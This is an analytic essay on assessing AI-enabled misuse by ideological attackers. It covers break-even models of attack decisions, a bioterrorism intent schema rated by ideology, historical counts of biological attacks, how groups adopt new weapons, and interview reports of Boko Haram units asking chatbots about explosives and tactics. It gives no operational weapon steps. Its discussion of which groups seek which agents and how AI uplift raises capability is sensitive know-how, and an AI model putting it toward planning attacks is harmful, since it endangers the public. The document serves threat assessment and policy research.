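The traditional approach in computer security is to defend against every possible attack. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley considers this appropriate where the stakes are very high, but not for financially motivated crime against two billion internet users, because most possible attacks would never pay. An ideological actor who has chosen a target is closer to the traditional case, so the fact that financially motivated criminals leave most weaknesses alone is poor evidence about what such a person would do. There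 are, however, many fewer such people.

### Testing the rule on terrorists

Hijacking also allows a direct comparison of motives. Dugan and colleagues analysed 826 hijacking attempts up to 1985 and estimated how three sets of measures affected the time until the next attempt: a Cuban law against hijacking, tighter passenger screening, and a package in early 1973 that included metal detectors and police at US checkpoints. The 1973 package significantly reduced non-terrorist hijackings, but none of the measures significantly affected terrorist hijackings.

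There are two reasons to be cautious about concluding that terrorists ignore incentives. First, the American measures applied at American airports, where only five of the terrorist hijackings started, and Dugan and colleagues had no data on other countries' policies. Second, the formula predicts a difference of this kind even if terrorists respond to the odds. If security cuts the chance of success from 60% to 30%, the profit-seeker in the example stops, but both ideologues carry on because 30% is still well above their break-even points. The study can't distinguish an attacker who doesn't care about the odds from one who cares but still finds them good enough.

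In *Terrorism*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2006) distinguishes three ways in which a terrorist might be irrational: failing to respond to incentives, departing from narrow self-interest, and holding systematically mistaken beliefs. Only the first would make the formula useless. Somebody who departs from self-interest has unusual values of *G*, *L* and *A*, and somebody with mistaken beliefs has the wrong *p*, but both still have a break-even point. Caplan thinks that the typical terrorist sympathiser is close to the economist's model of a person, while active terrorists arguably depart from it in both their self-sacrifice and their beliefs. The distinction between sympathisers and active terrorists is useful to an assessor because sympathisers are far more numerous, and better tools may tempt some of them to attack.

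The political scientist Robert Pape extends the strategic view even to suicide attacks. In a letter to the Washington Examiner, his co-author on *Cutting the Fuse* summarised their argument that groups use suicide terrorism to make foreign troops leave land the groups regard as their homeland. The book examines the eight largest suicide campaigns, alongside a database going back to the 1980s. Large campaigns are probably the work of unusually well-organised groups, so the pattern may not hold for small ones.

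Even if Pape is right about the groups, his argument does not explain the bombers' decisions. A leader who sends a recruit to die loses much less than the recruit does, so the two have different values of *L* for the same attack. Dugan and colleagues similarly suggest that a group may care more about publicity or status than about the punishment of individual members. An assessor therefore has to choose whose decision the formula describes.

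#### Belonging

Max Abrahms, also a political scientist, rejects the strategic view. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), he found that groups which attacked civilians more often than military targets systematically failed to achieve their policy aims. If they want political change, they keep choosing a method that doesn't deliver it. In *What Terrorists Really Want* (2008), he goes further and concludes that terrorists are rational people who mainly want "strong affective ties with fellow terrorists". The paper lists seven habits that strategic groups should not have, starting with attacking civilians. The security writer Bruce Schneier popularised the list under the title *The Seven Habits of Highly Ineffective Terrorists*.

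The failure rate damages the rational account less than it seems to, because a rational group might continue if it values victory enormously, overestimates its chances, or gains something else from the attacks. *The effectiveness of terrorism* notes that terrorism mostly fails to change policy but very often succeeds as communication. Cowen (2006), in *Terrorism as theater*, similarly treats an attack as a spectacle that helps a group raise money and inspire later attackers. Either view implies a large value for *A*, or a definition of success under which *p* is much higher.

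Chenoweth, Miller and colleagues (2009), in *What Makes Terrorists Tick*, reply that a strategic account can explain all seven habits once it includes the relationship between a group's leaders and their constituents. This is plausible, but it makes the strategic account harder to refute, since almost any behaviour may serve some purpose inside a group. Abrahms also looks inside groups in later work, and reports in *Why Groups Use Terrorism* (2015) that members further from the leadership are more inclined to attack civilians. The leaders may be weighing political gains while distant members are not, so a single break-even probability for the whole group could be wrong for both.

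On both accounts, though for different reasons, a large improvement in AI capability could have only a modest effect on how often groups attempt attacks. If a group wants concessions, AI can help its attack succeed but can't make a government give in afterwards, so the gain from better technology may be small. If members mainly want comradeship, they get much of it from belonging to the group, so a higher chance of success might hardly affect how often they attack. Better technology could matter more to a group that wants publicity, because a more spectacular attack brings more of it.

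#### Sacred values

The anthropologist Scott Atran and the psychologist Jeremy Ginges doubt that people can put everything they care about on one scale. They study sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money or comfort. Atran uses the term "devoted actor" for someone who holds such values and whose identity has merged with that of a group that shares them. In experiments, Ginges, Atran and colleagues asked Israelis and Palestinians about compromises over issues that many of them considered sacred. Among participants who considered the issue sacred, adding a material incentive to the compromise increased violent opposition to it, while a symbolic concession by the other side reduced it.

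This is a problem for the formula, because a payment for staying peaceful should make an attack less attractive, but the participants seem to have taken the offer of money as an insult. However, they were judging peace deals, not planning attacks, and people who refuse to sell a goal can still think carefully about how to reach it. Someone who would not give up a holy city at any price may still prefer a plan with a 50% chance of success to one with 5%. Sacred values therefore seem to be a stronger objection to estimates of *G* and *L*, and to safeguards that rely on cost, than to the idea that attackers care about *p*.

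#### Writing down what the group wants

Some decision analysts have tried to find out what a group values instead of assuming it. In *Identifying and Structuring the Objectives of Terrorists*, Keeney and von Winterfeldt (2010) start from the view that terrorists choose actions according to their values and beliefs, and they organise those values into a set of objectives. *Comparative Analysis of Terrorists' Objectives Hierarchies* applies the approach to al-Qaeda, ISIL and Hezbollah, using their leaders' statements and writings.

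An analyst can calculate *G* from a weighted list of the group's objectives instead of estimating it as a single number. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for harm to an enemy, 0.3 for attention and 0.2 for recruitment. An attack that would score 90, 100 and 40 on these objectives has a *G* of 83, and one that would score 30, 40 and 50 has a *G* of 37. The analyst can then ask which attack the group would prefer at given odds, and readers can dispute a particular weight instead of the whole estimate.

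The main weakness is the evidence. Leaders write to impress followers and frighten enemies, and if Abrahms is right about belonging, their statements may not describe what members want. The answers are also hard to check. *Validation of Proxy Random Utility Models for Adaptive Adversaries* (John and Rosoff, 2014) reports two validation studies of models that experts had built from public information. Both studies used political organisations that practise civil disobedience, which was a sensible choice and about the best that anyone could do safely, but such organisations are quite different from al-Qaeda.

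The structured objectives are the most useful of these approaches for an assessment, mainly because they don't require the assessor to settle the argument about rationality. The assessor can list belonging, publicity and political gains as objectives. The evidence doesn't support using only one of them for every group.

### Mixed motives

Many attackers want both money and something else. According to Landes, for example, some of the hijackers who went to Cuba had political purposes and others were escaping prosecution in the United States. Three kinds of mixed motive matter for AI misuse.

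A group with a cause still needs money. When it uses fraud or ransom to raise it, it should behave much like a profit-seeker in that operation, although it may avoid crimes that would embarrass the cause. An assessor modelling ransomware should therefore consider the purpose of the attack rather than the group's beliefs. Cowen's argument makes the boundary between attacks for money and attacks for a cause less clear, since a spectacular attack can itself bring in donations.

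Some criminals also have political sympathies. If the profit-seeker in the example likes the cause enough that *A* is 10, the break-even probability falls only from 40% to 33%, because the fear of prison still dominates. Sympathy may affect whom such a person attacks more than whether they attack.

The third mixture is a hired proxy, where a sponsor, which might be a state or a wealthy group, has the cause and the attacker wants the money. A fee that the attacker receives whatever happens enters the formula in the same place as martyrdom. With an upfront fee of 45, the profit-seeker's break-even probability is (50 + 10 − 45)/150, or 10%. A bonus of 450 for success gives the same break-even probability (60/600), and at those odds the sponsor's expected cost is also 45. Sponsors probably prefer the bonus when they can't tell whether the proxy really tried.

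This matters when an assessment excludes criminals because an attack would be unprofitable, as Banerjee and Aarne's does for tampering with AI models. The exclusion is reasonable as long as nobody is willing to cover the loss for the sake of a cause.

### Limits of the formula

The formula compares an attack with doing nothing, but most attackers have other options. At a 10% chance of success, the hard attack is worth 10 − 4.5 − 10 + 12 = 7.5 to the would-be martyr, so it passes the test. Now suppose that a simple attack would bring a gain of only 30, with an 80% chance of success, a cost of 2 and the same *L* and *A*. It is worth 24 − 1 − 2 + 12 = 33. The would-be martyr should choose the simple attack, and the AI model's help with the hard one makes no difference. Passing the break-even point is therefore necessary for an attempt but not sufficient, and the table above probably overstates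 the risk from hard attacks. (This is also one reason why violent groups tend to prefer reliable weapons.)

Attackers also make this choice more than once. Someone may spend months preparing, learn that the odds are worse than they thought, and stop or switch to another plan. The time and money already spent should no longer count, so a person who wouldn't have started had they known the odds may still rationally finish. Their values can also change. A friend's death or an argument within the group may alter *A* more than any new tool alters *p*, and the formula doesn't predict when that will happen or how many people it will affect.

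A more basic difficulty is that nobody can observe *A*. Landes complained that the fad theory of hijacking was tautological, because its supporters called hijacking fashionable when it rose and unfashionable when it fell. The same complaint applies to an analyst who raises *A* whenever somebody attacks against the odds. To predict anything, the analyst has to set *A* beforehand, perhaps from a group's writings or from how its members reacted to earlier failures.

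A small mistake in that choice can change the predicted decision. For the would-be martyr, the break-even probability is about 5% if *A* = 10 and about 1% if *A* = 14. If an AI model raises the chance of success from 2% to 4%, this person still doesn't attack if *A* = 10, and was going to attack anyway if *A* = 14. An assessment should report both results.

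## Judging which ideologies lead to which kinds of attack

In the break-even formula, *G* is what the attacker gains from success. An assessor can't set one value of *G* for all ideological attackers, because they define success differently. A separatist who wants a homeland needs people alive to live there, while a member of a doomsday cult may want nearly everyone dead. An assessment of biological misuse that gives both the same motive will be badly wrong about at least one of them.

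Biological weapons make a useful test case, because terrorism researchers have rated the main ideologies separately.

### A schema for biological attacks

Gary Ackerman, Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek published the Bioterrorism Classification Schema in an article on COVID-19 for *The Biological Threat* (2022), a special issue of CTC Sentinel, a counterterrorism journal from the US military academy at West Point. The schema is a grid whose rows list kinds of biological agent and ways of delivering them. Its columns classify attackers by both motive and organisation, because they judge that intent varies mainly with ideology and capability mainly with organisation. They add that ideology can also affect capability by helping or hindering a group in acquiring skills.

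They classify agents as contagious or non-contagious, and as crude or sophisticated. Crude agents need little or no training, while sophisticated ones need extensive expertise and high-end equipment. The table shows part of this grid, with their estimates of intent just before the pandemic.

| Motive | Crude, not contagious | Moderate, not contagious | Moderate, contagious | Sophisticated, contagious |
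|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamist extremist | High | High | High | Medium |
| Apocalyptic cult | Low | High | High | Very high |
| Ethno-nationalist | Medium | Medium | Very low | Very low |
| Extreme far right | Very high | High | Medium | Low |
| Extreme far left | Low | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| Animal rights and environmental | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Islamist extremists are the most motivated overall, according to the studies that the CTC Sentinel article draws on, but apocalyptic cults such as Aum Shinrikyo are probably the most interested in sophisticated weapons. Far-right extremists are most interested in crude agents. Ethno-nationalists are moderately interested in simpler attacks, and far-left groups have little interest in any. The ratings for animal rights and environmental extremists are based more on theoretical arguments than on past cases.

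A seventh category, idiosyncratic motives, covers people who act on a personal or professional grudge or a delusion. The article gives it no ratings because these motives vary too much, and recommends assessing each person separately. People in this category most often attack individuals.

Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek call their ratings preliminary. The ratings are expert judgements informed by a database of about a hundred incidents, so some cells in the grid must rest on very few cases or none. They also note that the grid largely agrees with expert consensus, but this is weak support when the experts have all studied the same incidents.

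Other research ranks the ideologies differently. A study by Thomas Guarrieri, described in a University of Maryland news item, found that extremists motivated by a single issue are more likely to pursue chemical or biological weapons than Islamist, far-right or far-left extremists. Wesley McCann, whose work the CTC Sentinel article cites, found that religious groups, especially Islamist ones, are significantly more likely to pursue biological weapons. Both findings may be right, because Guarrieri's covers individuals and includes chemical weapons, while McCann's covers groups and only biological weapons. An assessor should use the finding that matches the attacker in the threat model.

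#### Rating a plot

To rate a particular plot, an analyst takes the lowest of the relevant ratings, since every part of the plot has to work. In the article's first example, a small Islamist cell has high intent to use a certain agent but only medium intent to use the planned delivery method, so its intent for the plot is medium. Its capability is low by the same rule, and the overall threat is "Low-Moderate". If a group includes a scientist, the analyst uses the scientist's capability rating wherever it is higher than the group's.

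An assessor could represent an AI model in a similar way, and might find that the same uplift makes one extremist more dangerous but not another. Suppose a model gave a lone actor everything a lone scientist has (an overstatement, since the scientist also has access to a laboratory). The actor's capability with a moderate agent would rise from low to high. An Islamist extremist already has high intent, so the lower of the intent and capability ratings would also rise from low to high. For a far-left extremist, the lower rating would stay at very low, because lack of intent would still be the limit.

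### What the historical counts include

Researchers have counted biological attacks in several ways. The CTC Sentinel article uses the Global Terrorism Database and the *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*, both from START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland. Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023) analysed the successor to POICN in *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear*. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a 2015 risk analysis that separates bioterrorism from other biological crime.

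| Source of the count | Period | Biological cases | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Terrorism Database | 1970–2019 | 38 | Attacks and attempted attacks |
| POICN | 1990–2017 | 107 | Also plots and attempts to acquire an agent |
| Successor to POICN | 1990–2020 | 123 | Ideological cases, including toxins |
| 2015 risk analysis | 1972–2014 | 42 | Bioterrorism |
| 2015 risk analysis | 1990–2015 | 24 | Other biological crimes |

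The 38 cases in the first row come from more than 200,000 terrorist events, so fewer than one event in 5,000 involved a biological weapon. POICN has more cases over a shorter period, at least partly because it includes plots that never became attacks. An assessor estimating an attempt rate has to decide which of these cases count as attempts, and then use a success rate based on the same definition of an attempt.

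The reported death tolls from biological attacks are small but inconsistent. Tin and colleagues report 19 deaths from 123 biological events, an average of 0.15 per event, compared with 2.22 for chemical events. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* lists only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Definitions may explain part of the gap. Tin and colleagues count an event that involved both a chemical and a biological agent under both headings. Their separate death tolls add up to 984, but their overall total is 980, so they seem to have counted at least four deaths twice. Some of the 19 may therefore not have died from a biological agent.

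The databases also depend on public sources, so they probably miss events in countries with weak or restricted media. More years of data have added few events. START now lists 593 CBRN events of all kinds for 1990 to 2024, compared with 565 up to 2020.

According to the CTC Sentinel article, about 17% of the biological incidents in POICN (roughly 18 of 107) involved idiosyncratic motives. The figure is 23% in a related database of perpetrators. *A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN* (Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci, 2014) describes POICN as restricted to ideologically motivated cases, and START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Data Portal* gives the same scope for the databases that replaced it. These percentages may therefore be too low, because people with a purely personal grudge may have been left out. START keeps criminal cases in a separate database, so the main one alone is not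 enough to compare ideological attackers with profit-seeking ones.

### How ideology restrains attackers

In the schema, ethno-nationalists have a medium rating for moderate agents that aren't contagious and a very low rating for those that are. Apocalyptic cults have a high rating for both. These ratings measure motive rather than skill, so the difference is probably because ethno-nationalists have a community to protect from contagion.

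COVID-19 reached almost every country and infected people of every religion, class and political view. A group that releases a contagious disease can't predict which communities it will reach, and has to accept that it may kill the group's own supporters. The survivors may then turn against the group, which matters most to groups that rely on local support. Many groups also have goals that mass death wouldn't advance. For example, a group that wants a government to release prisoners needs that government to be able to respond.

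The pandemic showed every violent group what a contagious disease could do. Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek judged that this would increase interest in contagious agents among apocalyptic cults, environmental extremists and far-right extremists who want society to collapse. For most other groups, they expected interest to fall or stay very low. Nearly all the predicted changes were one step or less, and none affected agents that aren't contagious. These were predictions, not observations, but similar reasoning should apply to AI. News that a model makes biological weapons easier to build would encourage a few groups and make little difference to the rest.

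Some groups may accept attacks that harm their own side. In 2003 the Saudi cleric Nasir al-Fahd issued a religious ruling that permitted killing millions of people with unconventional weapons, even in areas with many Muslim residents. An assessor should check what a group's authorities have said about such harm before assuming the group would avoid it.

#### The Rajneeshees and RISE

In 1984 members of the Rajneeshee religious movement in Oregon spread salmonella to keep people from voting in a local election, but nobody died. RISE, a green anarchist group in 1970s Chicago, wanted to kill most of humanity and repopulate the Earth with enlightened environmentalists. The journalist Brendan Koerner writes that one of its founders reportedly imagined a group of eight couples. The authorities foiled the plot, and the two founders fled to Cuba.

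The Rajneeshees needed only an illness that would last past polling day, whereas RISE needed something that would kill billions of people, spare its own members and leave the planet fit to live on. Even this extreme aim limited RISE's choice of means. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) points out that it ruled out any method that would make the Earth uninhabitable.

Only the Rajneeshees, whose aim was modest, carried out their attack. A model with advanced biological knowledge would have added little to their existing abilities, but it might have helped RISE a great deal. An assessor who studied only completed attacks would therefore learn about the kind of attackers who least needed a model's help.

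The two cases also show the danger of classifying groups by type. An analyst might put the Rajneeshees with the apocalyptic cults because both were new religious movements. The schema rates apocalyptic cults as having little interest in crude agents, so the analyst would have expected the wrong kind of attack. Asking what the Rajneeshees wanted that year would have been a better guide.

### Why are biological attacks so rare?

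People rarely use biological weapons, perhaps because the weapons are hard to make, because other weapons suit their purposes better, or because they don't want to cause that kind of harm. The effect of AI depends on which explanation is right.

Suppose that 1,000 violent extremists make one biological attempt a year between them, and that an AI model then makes ten times as many of them able to make one. The past rate is consistent with three explanations, each of which leads to a different forecast. If all 1,000 wanted to try but only one was able to, there will now be ten attempts a year. If only two wanted to try and one of them was able to, there will be two. If all 1,000 were open to the idea but 999 found bombs more useful, and AI has also made bombs easier to build, there may still be only one.

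Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, who emphasised the first two explanations. A contagious weapon is hard to make and poorly suited to most purposes. Attackers can't time it or aim it, and they can't vaccinate their own people without revealing the plan. A bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is usually cheaper, quicker and more predictable. AI helps with those too, so Olvera concludes that it doesn't yet significantly change the calculation for an attacker.

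If difficulty were the only obstacle, the databases should contain many plots and few attacks. POICN includes plots but has only 107 cases, which suggests that most extremists never seriously try. This is only moderate evidence that difficulty isn't the only obstacle, because people who give up early when the task looks too hard may leave no trace.

Difficulty seems to stop many of those who pursue biological weapons. According to the CTC Sentinel article, 31% of the cases in which a lone actor pursued one ended in an attack, compared with 19% for formal organisations. Lone actors probably carried out attacks more often because they chose cruder agents.

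Experts also disagree about how many people could succeed. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans have the skill and access to misuse viral genomes. One estimated fewer than a hundred, and the other estimated thousands or tens of thousands. The two disagreed mainly about how hard one laboratory step is and whether colleagues would notice somebody working at night. If experts differ this much about how many people are capable now, estimates of how many AI would add should have very wide margins of error.

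The explanations probably apply to different attackers. An inability to aim a disease is a drawback only for people who care whom it kills, and uncontrolled spread was what attracted RISE. Poor fit is therefore a good reason to expect little change among separatists and most other groups with limited goals, but not among the few groups that want indiscriminate death, for whom difficulty may be the main obstacle. An assessor should estimate AI's effect on those groups separately instead of applying one multiplier to the whole historical rate.

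New technology could also weaken each explanation. Olvera mentions three ways this could happen. Automated laboratories could reduce the skill required. Weapons aimed at particular ancestries could appeal to new attackers, if such weapons ever became feasible. Economic upheaval could leave more people wanting to do harm.

### Motives that the older categories miss

#### Nihilistic violence

Some people want destruction for its own sake, a motive usually called nihilistic. It fits the schema poorly because apocalyptic cults generally expect something better to follow the catastrophe, and the idiosyncratic category has no ratings. The historical counts may also miss nihilistic attackers, since the Global Terrorism Database defines terrorism as the pursuit of a political, economic, religious or social goal through fear, coercion or intimidation, and someone who only wants everybody dead might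 not meet that definition.

Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people would like to end humanity. Their examples include people whose depression or trauma leads them to something like a murder-suicide on a vast scale. Such a person has no supporters to lose or community to protect, so none of the usual restraints apply. Depression and trauma are far too common to serve as warning signs.

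The protection, in their view, is that harm on this scale is much harder for one person than for several, and several people need a shared belief to work together. Few beliefs could serve. Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest three:

- A corrupt world must be destroyed to make way for a better one.
- Humanity, or at least civilisation, must end so that the rest of nature can flourish.
- Reducing suffering matters so much that ending all human life would be a kindness. They know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted this view.

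One paper concludes that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near to medium term. But it dates from 2023, and part of its argument depends on attackers needing accomplices. If an AI model can do work that once took several skilled people, a nihilist no longer has to find others who want to destroy humanity. A plot without accomplices would also lack the people most likely to have second thoughts or call the police.

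#### Grievance against AI

Violence against new technology has a long history. The Luddites broke nearly a thousand knitting frames in the first three months of their 1811 campaign, and Ted Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, spent 17 years sending bombs to computer scientists, geneticists and others. Two incidents in April 2026 suggest that AI is becoming a target. Somebody fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Four days later, according to prosecutors, a 20-year-old from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. In writings found by investigators, the suspect warned that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction.

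In *Stop the Machines*, the political scientist Mauro Lubrano distinguishes three sources of anti-technology extremism: economic loss, loss of meaning and identity, and fear that technology threatens humanity or nature. These motives may lead attackers to choose different targets. A person who has lost a job might blame an employer, while one who fears extinction is more likely to blame an AI laboratory. An AI researcher who comes to see the work as immoral is a separate case, because they already have access that an outsider would struggle to get.

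Attackers who hate AI also complicate estimates of uplift, because some of them may refuse to use it. Relying on this would be unwise, since others may see no contradiction in using an AI system against the company that developed it.

Worry about AI is common and often well founded. Hundreds of millions of people have some reason to feel it, and only a few have allegedly attacked anyone, so treating criticism of AI as a sign of extremism would be useless for predicting attacks. It could also increase the risk by persuading people that peaceful complaint achieves nothing.

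### Filling in one row of an intent table

An assessor can record these judgements in a table with a row for each motive and a column for each kind of harm. The schema has no row for opposition to AI, so the assessor has to create one.

The assessor first defines the motive narrowly. "Anti-technology" is too broad, so the row covers people already prepared to use violence to stop AI development because they believe it endangers humanity. For each harm, the assessor asks whether it would advance that goal, whether it would hurt people the attacker wants to protect, and whether there are past cases. The ratings below are illustrative, and the row is shown as a column to leave room for the reasons.

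| Harm | Intent | Reasons | What would change the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to AI facilities | High | Could slow development directly; earlier campaigns destroyed machinery | Signs that attackers think damage would not slow development |
| Attacks on people in the industry or on officials | High | The alleged attacks of April 2026; Kaczynski's bombs | Evidence that the suspects had other motives |
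| Cyberattack on an AI developer | Medium | Fits the goal, but the cases above were all physical | A confirmed case |
| Mass killing of the public | Low | The victims are people the attacker wants to save | Writings that blame ordinary users of AI |
| Release of a contagious disease | Very low | Could cause the catastrophe the attacker fears | A shift towards wanting civilisation to collapse |

The last two ratings depend almost entirely on the definition of the motive. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe Kaczynski as someone who would have been happy to destroy civilisation and return humanity to the Stone Age. Someone with that goal belongs in another row, with higher ratings for mass killing and disease, even though a newspaper might call people in both rows anti-technology extremists.

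The row contains only intent, so the assessor must combine it with capability. It adds very little to the risk estimate if a new model is much better at biology but nothing else, and more if the model is much better at breaking into computers. "Very low" should not become zero, because people's goals can change and a few people may hold contradictory beliefs.

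## Estimating how violent groups take up new technology

An intent rating records what a group wants to do, but a group that wants to try something new still has to learn how. *Aptitude for Destruction, Volume 2* (Jackson, Baker and colleagues, 2005), a set of RAND case studies, describes learning as the link between what a group wants to do and its ability to do it. To include learning in a threat model, an assessor needs to estimate how long groups take to adopt a technology once it exists, and how many ever adopt it.

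### Why most groups copy

Most violent groups are cautious about technology. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from a Washington think tank, attributes this to the consequences of failure. A new type of bomb that doesn't explode wastes scarce time and money and embarrasses the group, and testing it beforehand can attract the police. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Groups usually wait until a technology is on general sale, or until armies and companies have shown that it works. Even the attacks of 11 September 2001 combined two old methods, hijacking and suicide attack.

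Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, summarise several theories of which technologies violent groups adopt. Audrey Kurth Cronin argues that extremists choose tools that are cheap, simple, portable, easy to hide and available in shops. Michael Horowitz, who studied the spread of suicide bombing, emphasises a group's internal capacity to change and its links to other groups. Brian Jackson and Michael Kenney emphasise that a group needs tacit knowledge, which people get only from practice, as well as the explicit knowledge found in manuals.

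These theories lead to different predictions about AI. A chatbot meets nearly all of Cronin's criteria, so most groups should try one. Horowitz's theory suggests that organised use will occur mainly in groups with spare capacity and good connections. If Kenney is right that practical experience matters most, many groups could use chatbots every day and gain little from them. All three predictions could be correct, because the first is about trying a tool, the second about organising its use, and the third about benefiting from it.

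Control of territory also affects whether a group can take up a new technology. In *The Terrorists' Dilemma*, Jacob Shapiro points out that time spent hiding can't be spent planning attacks, and that intelligence agencies can intercept the messages leaders need to send to run an organisation. A new technology often makes these problems worse because it requires suppliers, trainers and tests. Safe territory presumably helps because a group that controls a forest camp can hold a training course there, while a hunted cell in a city can't.

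Ideology may affect which tools a group chooses. According to research that Broekaert and Clarke cite, Salafi-jihadists generally treat technology as morally neutral, whoever made it, while racist extremists tend to distrust technology companies and prefer to build their own tools. If this holds for AI, racist extremists may be more attracted to open-weight models.

### Dying for a cause and distrusting a weapon

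Even a group whose members are willing to die has reason to avoid untested weapons. Their willingness makes only one consequence of failure, their own death, matter less. Someone who expects to die in an attack gets a single attempt, and a weapon that doesn't work wastes it. One former fighter told the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy", according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

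The organisation also has members it can't easily replace, so it can value the death of a volunteer and still protect its bomb-makers. The Islamic State (ISIS) became very good at building car bombs in Iraq and Syria, but Broekaert and Clarke report that the bombs got worse towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the engineers had died.

Whether a group should adopt a new weapon can depend on how many attacks it expects to carry out. In an invented example, a proven bomb works 80% of the time and is worth 10 to the group when it does, while a new weapon works 20% of the time and is worth 30. The bomb has an expected value of 8 and the new weapon 6, so the group should prefer the bomb even if it doesn't count the attacker's death as a loss. Now suppose that after ten attacks' worth of practice, the new weapon would work 40% of the time, for an expected value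 of 12. The group would lose 2 on each of the ten attacks and gain 4 on each later one, so it would recover its losses after five more. An organisation that expects to carry out dozens of attacks could reasonably accept those early losses, but a cell planning one attack would have no chance to recover them.

If an AI model cut the practice from ten attacks to two, the group would give up only 4 and recover it with the next attack. AI could therefore make groups more innovative without making them more reckless.

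Fishman (2026) argues in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* that terrorists accept imprecise weapons more readily than armies do. This is consistent with terrorists being cautious about new technology, because they still need weapons that work reliably. A group that wants to hit a crowd may be able to use a drone that can't tell a soldier from a farmer, which would be a liability to most armies, but it can't use one that fails to take off.

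### Aum Shinrikyo's two programmes

Aum Shinrikyo was an exception to the usual pattern of copying. It had money and many scientists and engineers, and it tried to make both chemical and biological weapons. The $69 million chemical programme produced the sarin that members released on the Tokyo subway. The biological programme failed, although Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, describes it as the most extensive yet discovered outside a state.

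Because the two programmes shared leaders and funding, the difference between them probably stems more from the technologies than from the group. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton studied both programmes for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), partly through long interviews with key members, some of them on death row. At the study's launch, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). In Jackson's terms, more of the chemical work depended on explicit knowledge.

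An assessor who looked only at Aum's budget and staff would have expected both programmes to succeed. The early biological failures might have suggested that the group would give up, but Bleek concludes that repeated failure did not dissuade it. The break-even formula suggests some reasons. The group was apocalyptic and placed an enormous value on success, it had the money to keep trying, and failure had few consequences because the authorities did not recognise the biological attempts for what they were.

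Persistence helps only if the attempts have a chance of working. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance, ten attempts would give about a 40% chance of at least one success. But if every attempt fails because the group lacks the same skill, trying again doesn't help. An AI model that supplied the missing skill would improve every later attempt. This is a reason to worry more about a well-funded group that keeps failing than its record suggests. Aum is only one group, however, and NTI, which describes it as a key data point for assessing bioterrorism, also stresses how few cases there are.

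### Armed drones

The Islamic State adopted drones gradually. According to Broekaert and Clarke, it first used them to film propaganda, and later to observe the enemy during artillery and car-bomb attacks and to drop explosives. It built this programme from commercially available equipment, without a state sponsor.

Many analysts did not expect the Islamic State to adapt small drones. Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, whom Broekaert and Clarke quote, admits he was one of them. These analysts had imagined terrorists trying to fly something like the American Predator, which US air power would easily have shot down. They wrongly assumed that an attacker would want the same version of a technology that an army would.

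Other groups have used drones in other ways. CSIS reports that Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistan-based group, used a drone to drop one of its members into Punjab in 2023. The Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), a faction of the Nigerian jihadist movement Boko Haram, first used drones for surveillance. It later sent four drones carrying grenades against a military base in Borno state, which Acts Social's *Digital Shadows* describes as the group's first direct attack with drones.

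That attack came years after the Islamic State had dropped explosives from drones in Iraq and Syria, although ISWAP belongs to the same network. Capabilities evidently don't spread at once between linked groups. An assessor should also record a separate date for each type of use. ISWAP flew drones for surveillance before it armed them, so an assessor who recorded only one date would have either expected armed attacks too soon or missed the warning from the surveillance flights.

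### What groups have done with AI

#### Boko Haram

The most detailed evidence comes from Juelich's *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, published in July 2026 by the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria. They came from both main factions, ISWAP and its rival JAS, and said they had used tools including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

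The interviewees described an organised system. Foreign operatives, some linked to the Islamic State, trained selected commanders between 2023 and 2025, and one session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. Both factions set up AI units, which had five to twenty members according to ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they passed questions up to a commander or the unit, who asked the AI system and sent back an answer. This fits Shapiro's account well, since the leaders kept control and limited the number of people who could give the group away, but answers took longer.

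The units asked for help before, during and after attacks, including with explosives, captured weapons, tactics and logistics. Some interviewees were open to mass-casualty weapons, but the group's use of AI remained conventional.

Former members may exaggerate in these accounts, or tell a researcher what they think the researcher wants to hear. But Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, and it seems unlikely that members of two rival factions would independently make up the same system. France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) adds that Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, considers the interviews consistent with his own findings. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes the use of AI by African terrorist groups as emerging and not very sophisticated. This doesn't necessarily contradict the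 interviews, because a group can be well organised in its use of AI even if its members only type questions into an ordinary chatbot.

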